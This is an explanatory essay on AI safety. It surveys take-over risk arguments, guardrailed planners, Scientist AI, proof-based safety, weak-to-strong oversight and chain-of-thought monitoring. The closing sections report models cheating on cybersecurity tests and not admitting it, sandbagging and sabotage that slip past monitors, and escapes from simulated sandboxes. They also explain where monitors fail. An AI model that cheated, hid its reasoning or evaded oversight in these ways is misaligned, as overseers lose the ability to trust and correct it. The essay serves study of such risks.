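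They didn't promise that this would go smoothly. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also conceded that governments had done little about resilience, and blamed this partly on the American government's difficulty in carrying out ordinary policy. This is a serious problem for their plan, because if a new attack becomes widely available within months and a school district needs years to prepare, the district will learn by being attacked.

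### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers will have no chance to learn from a failure with the most powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide history into a period before any AI could kill everyone and a period after. Developers can correct their mistakes in the first period, but in the second their methods have to work on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to correct it.

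They argue that earlier practice helps less than one would hope, because a weak AI that behaves well has never had the real opportunity to take over that a more powerful one will have. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it has left. They also compare it to running a nuclear reactor, which can go wrong faster than people can react, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one gap the designers missed. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

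Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn how from earlier experiments and failures. Clara Collier made a related criticism in her review of the book, *More Was Possible* (2025). She thought its argument depended on AI becoming vastly more capable in a sudden jump, an assumption the book did little to defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can study many systems that are nearly as powerful as the first dangerous one.

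Narayanan and Kapoor reject the division into two periods. According to *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they argued in May 2025 that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They regard deception by an AI as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage because they can look inside the system. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

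Gradual progress is the best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't remove the first real test. A trapeze artist who has practised a thousand times over a net can expect the first performance without one to go much the same way, because the trapeze swings as it did before. But a model that can tell testing from real use might behave differently in each.

Developers can't leave the safety work until the last moment either. Hatz reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Soviet spies stole many of the project's secrets despite tight security. Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak in the same way, so rivals would be close behind and the leading developer would have very little time for research on safety and control.

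### Two nuclear calculations

Engineers sometimes succeed at something they can't rehearse. In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cords from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. Nobody could test the whole landing on Earth, so the engineers tested the parts and relied on well-understood physics. Nuclear weapons scientists also had to rely on calculations before trying something new, and two of their calculations turned out very differently.

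In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could start nuclear reactions in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Colleagues soon judged this practically impossible. In 1946, after the first atomic bombs but before the first hydrogen bomb, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Burning air would spread only if the reactions released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts more readily than seemed plausible, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the temperature where the margin was smallest, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. They still recommended more work, because the argument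 was complicated and they had little experimental data.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Nielsen explains that the fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers thought only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and did so far faster than they had expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and the number it killed is still disputed.

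The ignition calculation only had to show that one quantity stayed smaller than another, so the physicists could exaggerate the danger on purpose and check that the result still showed no ignition. Bravo's designers needed the right number, and they had left out a reaction that mattered. Being more careful with the reactions they had included wouldn't have helped. The ignition calculation might have had a similar gap, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the Bravo calculation instead. Bravo had victims, but everyone else survived and could learn from it.

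AI developers have no such physics for a new model. They can predict fairly well how its average error will fall as they train it on more data, but not everything it will be able to do. They can sometimes make a cruder version of the ignition argument, without knowing the model's goals, by showing that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. But this argument no longer works once a model is strong enough to cause one, and in August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

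## Can an AI be built so that it cannot break its constraints?

Once developers can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do great harm, they need another reason to believe that it won't. Some researchers look for that reason in the system's design. LeCun thinks engineers can build an AI that plans under limits it cannot break. Bengio, who is far more worried than LeCun, wants an AI that predicts events but has no goals, so that people can use it to check systems that have goals. David Dalrymple, who ran a British government research programme on the subject until 2026, wanted mathematical proof of safety.

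### A planner with hard limits

LeCun calls his design *objective-driven AI*. Its central part is a *world model*, which LeCun and Manyika describe as a program that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. By repeating this for each action in a plan, the system can predict the plan's result before acting.

Suppose the network agent is built this way and has to free up disk space. It works in five steps:

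1. It proposes a plan *a*, which is a sequence of actions.
2. The world model *M* starts from the present state *s* and predicts the outcome, *M*(*s*, *a*).
3. A task cost *C* scores the predicted outcome. Here it could be the amount of disk space still in use.
4. Guardrail terms *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on check the predicted outcome against each rule. One of them could count the files that would have no copy left anywhere.
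5. The agent discards every plan that breaks a rule, and carries out the cheapest of the rest.

In mathematical form, the agent chooses the plan *a* that

minimises *C*(*M*(*s*, *a*)), subject to *g*ᵢ(*M*(*s*, *a*)) ≤ 0 for every rule *i*

This improves on the penalties in the coffee robot example, because a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, but no gain allows the system to cross a hard limit. In the 2025 discussion recorded by dig.watch, LeCun said that such a system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

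An AI can be built so that it cannot break its constraints if its software has no bugs, but this guarantee covers only the constraints as written, applied to the outcomes the AI predicts. The agent can obey every constraint and still cause the harm people wanted to prevent. If the rule protects files but nobody thought to mention database records, the agent may wipe the database. If its world model wrongly predicts that a second copy exists on another server, it may delete the only copy.

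### Nine bad plans

Prediction errors do more damage than one might expect, because the agent searches for the best plan. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, 900 of which would destroy the last copy of something. A good world model misjudges only 1% of those 900, so the guardrail rejects 891 of them and lets nine through, along with the 100 harmless plans.

An agent that picked at random from these 109 plans would choose a bad one about 8% of the time. But this agent picks the plan that frees the most space, and a plan that deletes last copies as well as duplicates frees more. So it picks one of the nine bad plans in this set and breaks the rule, even though its world model was right about 99% of all the bad plans.

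Searching through more plans makes this worse. If the world model's errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan gets through is:

| Plans considered | Plans that break the rule | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 900 | Over 99.9% |

The last figure would fall to 1% only if the world model misjudged no more than about 1 bad plan in 90,000. Real errors are seldom independent, since a model that misjudges one plan will probably misjudge similar ones. This makes it less likely that at least one bad plan gets through, but if one does, others probably will too.

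The example also assumes that breaking the rule helps with the task. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to prefer the nine. But people mostly write rules against things that somebody would gain by doing.

LeCun gave a partial answer when he told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. The agent could then reject any plan whose outcome was uncertain, though it would reject some good plans too. This check catches a wrong prediction only if the system rates that prediction as unreliable, and if it catches eight of the nine bad plans, the agent picks the ninth.

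### A predictor without goals

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued that the danger comes from goals, because every scenario in which people lose control of AI involves a system that pursues goals, sometimes ones that nobody gave it. He proposed a *Scientist AI*, designed to explain the world without trying to achieve anything in it. LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal, is developing Scientist AI.

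Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero argue that agency depends on a system's affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. They want to limit the first two while increasing the third.

The central component, the Predictor, is trained differently from a chatbot in two main ways. The first is what it learns from text. Bengio says developers now train a model like an actor, first to imitate people and then to please them, whereas he would train it like a psychologist, who tries to understand why people say things. Suppose a job applicant tells an interviewer, "I agree with you." She may mean it, or she may just want the job. LawZero would record in the training data that she *said* she agreed, which is true either way, and the Predictor would learn to weigh the possible explanations.

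The second difference is that LawZero's method never uses the effects of a prediction as a reward, so training gives the Predictor no reason to influence events. If a famous forecaster announces that a bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for such successes could learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts LawZero's method with training an assistant to please, which teaches it to "care" about the consequences of its own outputs and can produce goals that nobody intended.

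*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper from LawZero and several universities, gives a formal argument for the design. Training aims to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach from its starting assumptions and the evidence. The paper argues that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. These guarantees cover goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but they don't stop somebody from building it into an agent. Bengio accepts that an intelligent machine without goals could still be dangerous in the wrong hands.

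He wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail for agents that people don't trust. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are, and other software compares these estimates with preset limits before allowing the patch. In its simplest form, the rule is to allow action *a* only if

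P(harm | *a*, evidence) < limit

where the left side is the probability of harm given the action and the evidence. Bengio's main point is that nobody needs goals to estimate this probability. He compares the agent to a prisoner and the Predictor to the guard who holds the keys. The prisoner may be deceptive, but the guard must not be. Developers already use monitors, but he thinks they are too weak to hold back very powerful agents, and that a more capable agent acting as the monitor might itself deceive people.

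This is a good reason to separate the Predictor from the agent, but the nine bad plans are still a problem. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes is searching for the Predictor's mistakes, whether or not that is its goal. An exact Bayesian predictor would assign a high risk to any plan whose safety the evidence left in serious doubt, but a trained network only approximates one. Developers can limit the number of attempts and treat repeated refusals as a warning. *AI Safety* also recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

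LawZero has yet to show that its design works in a large system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

### Proof instead of testing

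Bengio and Russell also worked with Dalrymple on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). According to Dalrymple's profile on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the paper's framework has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. For example, imagine an AI that controls a pump filling a water tank, which must never rise above 10 metres. Each minute a drain removes a tenth of the water, and the pump can add at most 1 metre. If the level is now 10 metres or less, then a minute later it is at most

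0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 metres

The same reasoning applies to the next minute and every minute after that, so the water never rises above 10 metres, whatever the AI does. Engineers don't need to understand the AI or trust it. But the proof relies on a world model in which only the pump adds water. If heavy rain adds half a metre in a minute, the level can reach 10.5 metres, even though the arithmetic is correct.

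*Formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to check software or hardware, already works for some small, important programs. One is seL4, the core of an operating system. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS in which teams of testers attacked real vehicles containing seL4 and other verified components. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the components withstood the attacks, even in a helicopter. But seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C code, and its developers spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof. Ammann concedes that verification effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

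AI could do much of that work. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put inside a containment vessel to get useful energy. The AI he proposed would work in a closed environment, write a program and prove that the program met the specification. People would then take out the program and leave the AI inside. The program could include small neural networks that each do a single job.

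This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The equations of fluid flow, for instance, are very hard to solve, but a computer can measure how far a proposed solution departs from them. The checker can therefore be a small program that people understand, even if an AI they don't understand found the proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) adds that an AI has less room to cheat, because a proof, unlike a test, has to cover every case.

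For a superintelligent AI, Dalrymple would go further and give it only problems with a single correct answer. An AI that can choose among a thousand acceptable designs might choose one that helps it escape. If only one answer is correct, the AI can give it or refuse, and neither choice gives it any power. Tiebreakers can make more problems fit this rule. For example, someone could ask for the shortest delivery route, with ties going to the route whose street names come first alphabetically. Dalrymple estimates such problems account for only 5% to 12% of GDP.

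### The programme runs short of time

When Dalrymple set out the first version of this plan in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, later backed it with £59 million. The agency aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that checked those guarantees.

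In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI to use its tools. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says that £18 million meant for this work went to the mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control, which now often communicate over the internet.

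In January 2026 Dalrymple told The Guardian that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him saying the science needed to justify that assumption was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure." He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides, which people might still manage in time.

Ammann makes a similar retreat in her new plan, from May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027, when Dalrymple expects the first useful tools for modelling physical systems.

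By the time of the podcast, Dalrymple had left ARIA. He still thought the approach was technically feasible, but said it would have to be ready now to serve as the main defence against superintelligence. He mostly blamed politics. China was trying to make its own advanced chip-making machines, he said, and he no longer thought either side would agree to slow down.

He had also become much more optimistic, and put the risk of catastrophe below 5%. He expects many AI systems to be well aligned and to use proofs to cooperate against the others. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of proof, he bases much of his optimism on recent models about which little has been proved. His main evidence is that they have impressed him with their wisdom in long conversations, and he admits that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else.

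### Can anyone write down what harm is?

All these designs need somebody to specify what the system must not do. LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails was not as difficult as people had made out, because it was somewhat like designing laws for people. By the 2025 discussion he was more cautious, calling it "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one.

The comparison with laws is less reassuring than he suggests. Clever accountants find legal ways around even the longest tax codes, and an AI planner that searches thousands of options a second would be more like those accountants than like an ordinary taxpayer.

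Bengio's Predictor avoids some of this difficulty because it works with statements in ordinary language. People could ask it whether an action is likely to injure someone, without first turning "injure" into a formula. They would still have to choose the questions and decide how much risk to accept. A hospital might accept a 1% risk of losing a day's records when it switches off a computer for repairs, but not a 1% risk of killing a patient.

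Dalrymple's answer is to use AI only for jobs where people can reliably audit the specification. His example is a factory that makes protective masks for a pandemic. Its owners only have to prove that the robots make masks and nothing else, rather than define everything the robots must never do. This is convincing for a mask factory, but it leaves out most of what people now use AI agents for.

Ammann sees the same problem from the auditor's side. As AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so her programme is building tools to look for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It is also funding research on how the people affected should decide what risks are acceptable, a political question that proofs cannot settle.

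### Predicting people

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, worried that a world model merely moves the uncertainty. Instead of trusting the AI, he would have to trust the model used to judge whether the AI's actions are safe.

Dalrymple replied that good scientific theories are simple, unlike good engineering designs, so people can check them. He thinks science already has the right theories at the scale of power grids and factories, although it might take hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, to audit them all. A world model also doesn't have to forecast everything. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but it might still be possible to prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%.

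Ammann would add a monitor that compares events with the world model's predictions, and a backup controller that can take over. In the water tank, the monitor would detect the level rising faster than the pump alone could raise it, and the backup could shut off the pump before the tank overflowed.

These answers work well for tanks and power grids but much less well for people, whose behaviour does not follow short equations and may change once they know about a safeguard. The network agent's world model would have to predict whether a tired employee will approve a request without reading it, or whether an intruder has stolen her password.

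Another difficulty is that a guardrail can only check what the world model's prediction contains. LeCun himself says that a useful model must leave out details it can't predict, and that predictions further ahead have to leave out more. If the model predicts how much disk space will be free next month but not which files will remain, a guardrail against losing files can't check whether any will be lost.

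### Who would pay for it?

Dalrymple's estimate implies that his strictest method can be used in only about a tenth of the economy. A company that used only that method would give up most of the market to competitors with ordinary models. Even where proof is possible, somebody has to pay for the specification, the world model and the audit.

Proponents mainly reply that costs will fall. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much cheaper, and thinks better control of systems such as power grids and supply chains could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. LawZero's guardrail would let companies keep their existing models. The people behind it told The Logic that they would celebrate if competitors' models became so safe that nobody bought their product.

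Aircraft makers pay for similar work because regulators won't certify an aircraft without it. In an interview a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of a jetliner blowing up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, pointed out how heavily governments regulate aviation. LeCun answered that medical and driver-assistance AI also needs official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small.

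### Values from the start of training

Aydin and colleagues propose a different way to build safety in, which they call *model raising*. Developers now give a model most of its knowledge and skills in pre-training and try to align it afterwards. Aydin and colleagues think this leaves the model with superficial values that users can bypass, so they want to include the values in the training data from the start.

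They would rewrite the data as the experiences of a single "I". For example, a model would receive the text of *Moby Dick* as part of a passage in which the "I" sits down to read it. In later passages, a grandfather might explain forestry and, along the way, why people should look after forests. The data would go from simple to complex, as at school, with definitions of honesty first and difficult ethical dilemmas much later. They hope that skills and values learned together will be hard to separate.

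Rewriting that much text by hand is impossible, so an existing model would do it. Aydin and colleagues accept that such models are easy to misuse, but argue that this hardly matters in a closed environment where nobody is trying to misuse them. This argument addresses malicious users, but not faults in the existing model's values, which it could pass on to the model trained on the rewritten text. Companies may also prefer a neutral model that they can adapt to many products.

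Model raising is still a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. The method also offers no guarantee like LeCun's, because a trained habit can be broken. An obvious first experiment would be to raise a small model this way and see whether its values survive further training. Aydin and colleagues say that the method may not be enough by itself but could add another layer of protection.

### Today's language models

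None of these designs can yet guarantee what a model like Claude or GPT will say or do. LeCun says his design doesn't describe such models. A language model, he says, gets its objective from the user's prompt, which specifies it only weakly because the result depends on how the model was trained. A pure language model also doesn't search through plans and discard those that break a rule. It produces its answer piece by piece, and training makes good answers more likely without ruling out bad ones.

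Some newer systems do a simple form of search, in which they generate many possible answers and use a second network to choose the best. Developers could add a guardrail at the selection step, but it would have the same weakness as the guardrail that let nine bad plans through.

Developers can apply some of these ideas to the software around a model. A language model can write a program along with a proof that a small checker verifies. Engineers can also verify the software that controls a model's access. For the network agent, they could prove that no command it sends will reach the backup server. The proof would hold however clever the agent became, as long as the specification covered every route to the server and the hardware worked as expected. It wouldn't cover the agent's advice, though, and an employee might delete the backups herself because she trusted the agent's claim that they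 were out of date.

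## Can people check systems more capable than they are?

When the network agent reports that the backups are out of date, an employee can check the date on the latest one. This takes her a minute and far less skill than running the network. If people can check most of an AI system's work this easily, they can oversee systems much more capable than they are, especially if other AI systems help them check.

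### Checking and doing

Mathematics is a good example of work that is easier to check than to do. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used it to find new results on ten open problems, for roughly $2,000 in computing at its previous model's prices. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, much as in Dalrymple's plan. Mathematicians still have to check that each theorem means what OpenAI says it means, as Zvi Mowshowitz cautions alongside his praise in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

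Software can be much harder to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could run the program to see whether it works, but they couldn't reliably tell whether it was safe. At a guessed rate of 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read it all. If she misunderstood even one harmful line, she could approve an unsafe program.

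A second AI could read the code for her. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weaker model monitors a stronger one better when it has more computing time. Access to the stronger model's written reasoning improves the monitoring further and increases the benefit of the extra time. Asking the stronger model follow-up questions also helped. So people might be able to use a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one they don't, provided the gap in capability isn't too wide.

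### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

Burns and his colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could train a model that knows more than they do. Nobody had a superhuman model to try this on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one as the student. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers, then had it answer new questions, mistakes included.
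2. They trained the large model on the small model's answers.
3. They trained the same large model separately on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0.

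When a model about as good as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adjusting the training to encourage confident answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's, raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues think this works because the large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so the supervisor only has to indicate which task to do.

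The results were much worse for *reward modelling*, in which a model learns to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people will prefer. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train models to behave well. No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

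They also pointed out two ways their experiment may have been too easy. First, the large model's pre-training data included plenty of human work, so it had already seen answers as good as the ones they wanted from it. A superhuman model would have to give answers better than anything people had written. Second, a superhuman model would be very good at predicting people, so it might learn to say what its supervisors would believe, including their errors. The large model in the experiment also had no reason to mislead its supervisor.

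Later theoretical work supports part of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak supervisor's quality is one of the main limits on the student, and that too much training on the supervisor's answers makes the student learn the mistakes in them. Other researchers have tried to help the weaker party judge better, for example through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as a way to bring out information that the judge would otherwise miss.

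### Guards and Houdinis

None of this tells a developer how far an overseer can fall behind before oversight stops working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure it. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini, named after the escape artist, from getting away with something. They then rated the players with the Elo system, which chess organisations use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*,

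chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the power of ten is 10⁰ = 1, so the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the power is 10¹ = 10, so it wins about 9% of the time (1/11).

| Guard's deficit in points | Chance that the Guard wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

These ratings measure skill at one game, and each model has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat while the model was too weak to understand the game, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model had mastered the game. A model that is 400 points behind another in general ability may therefore be behind by much less, or by more, in a particular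 game.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success, 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must work out which player is secretly killing them | Helps both sides, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Helps both sides, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
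| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from an imaginary company | Helps the Guard but hardly the Houdini | 9.4% |

The researchers estimated the figures in the last column from curves fitted to the results, assuming the best possible use of the stepwise method described below. A judge who tosses a coin would be right 50% of the time, so debate is less of a success than it looks.

The games give some reasons for optimism. In three of the four, the Guard gained more from greater ability than the Houdini did. In Backdoor Code, where the Houdini gained more, smarter models made working backdoors more often but weren't better at hiding them. But gaining faster doesn't help a Guard much if it starts too far behind, which is why the estimates for Mafia and Wargames are so low.

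### One step at a time

Developers might oversee a much more capable system more reliably by working up to it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

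Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game when the two sides have equal general ability, and that each side gains one game point for each point of ability. The system to be overseen is 400 points more capable than the Guard, so in a single step the Guard loses its advantage and has a 50% chance of winning. If the developer uses two steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each and wins each 76% of the time. Its chance of winning both is 0.76², or about 58%. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%, so two is best.

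Now suppose the Houdini has a 100-point advantage when the two sides are equally capable. The overseer's chance of success is about 5% with one step and about 2% with two. Extra steps therefore help the overseer in a game that already favours it, but lower its chance of success in a game that favours the Houdini.

The researchers wanted numbers like these because other dangerous industries have them. American regulators want serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The best estimate from the researchers' games is about a 50% chance that oversight succeeds. They also calculated that if a developer has to succeed again with every new generation of models, and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven generations. With a 1% chance of failure, it takes 69 generations.

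None of the four percentages is a forecast for real AI. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a model that can role-play an escape may not be able to carry one out. The backdoors were simple, and people would often have found them obvious. Chatbot Arena is a rough measure of general ability, since it depends on which answers the public likes. The most useful finding is probably that the odds vary so much between tasks, because developers have some choice about which tasks oversight depends on. For example, they can ask a model for a proof instead of its opinion.

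### AI that does safety research

AI could also improve the methods of oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. This is encouraging because human safety researchers are scarce and an AI researcher can be copied. However, somebody has to recognise a failure before assigning an AI to fix it, so success with ten known failures is weaker evidence about failures nobody has noticed.

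Safety research is also hard to check. If an automated researcher says it has made a model more honest, people can rerun the honesty tests, but the model may have learned to pass them without becoming more honest. AISI gave a reason to worry about this in July, when it put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and found that all five sometimes cheated, by breaking a stated rule or going outside the task. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

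According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, so AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to training, which developers can change. But it warns that cheating is especially dangerous in work where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research. A company that lets AI do its safety research still needs people or other systems that can tell whether a better score reflects a real improvement.

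### Four places to look

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines what overseers can look at. AISI's summary lists four things: a model's internal activity, its *chain of thought* (the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts), its actions, and the messages it exchanges with other AI systems. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

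The chain of thought is the most convenient of the four. A monitor that reads it may find, in plain English, why the network agent deleted a folder, whereas one that sees only the deletion has to guess. In July 2025, researchers from several rival AI companies and AISI published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called such monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

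The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how long models will keep a chain of thought that people can read. Some developers might build models that reason entirely in internal states, with no text to read, and the experts were divided on whether such designs will become dominant. If they do, AISI says, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear. The experts also disagreed about whether watching actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm without a readable chain of thought. AISI recommends that developers preserve the chain of thought while they can, publish changes in how easy their models are to oversee, and develop other methods to fall back on.

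In a personal comment, Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, called current oversight "Not great, not terrible". He thought people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, but that this might be "easy-mode" compared with what was coming.

### Harder to monitor

One reason for confidence was that models had little control over their chains of thought, so they would have trouble keeping a plan out of them. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The researchers asked each model to solve a problem while following an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding a particular word. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

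Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this much better. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives Astra a score of 60.9% for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's monitorability had decreased. Astra was also less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

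OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid secret messages in its reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also stressed that most of these results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Those warnings also come from monitoring, so a model could trigger fewer of them simply because it is harder to monitor. But OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authority in other tests, and it would be odd to dismiss all of that evidence.

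Outsiders had some trouble seeing Astra's reasoning. According to The Stack, the model's system card says up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing when AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks. An independent review also found the raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret, though it was too early to call that a trend.

AISI's own results, published on 2 December, suggest that the problem is not confined to one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site ifeng reported these figures:

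| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problem solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named Derwent) |

The maths result matters because a monitor can read only what a model writes down. When models had to write out their reasoning for anything difficult, a complicated plan would have shown up in the text. Models still have to do this for the hardest problems, but they can now do considerably more without writing.

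AISI got the 45% sandbox result by testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, in the weakest of several simulated sandboxes. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. The figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Out of 100 runs, the model tried in about 36 and succeeded without an alarm in about 16. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

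AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when asked. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't know how often models do this in normal use. It thinks monitoring is still useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. AISI also wrote to the Prime Minister (see "Have safeguards kept up with capability so far?").

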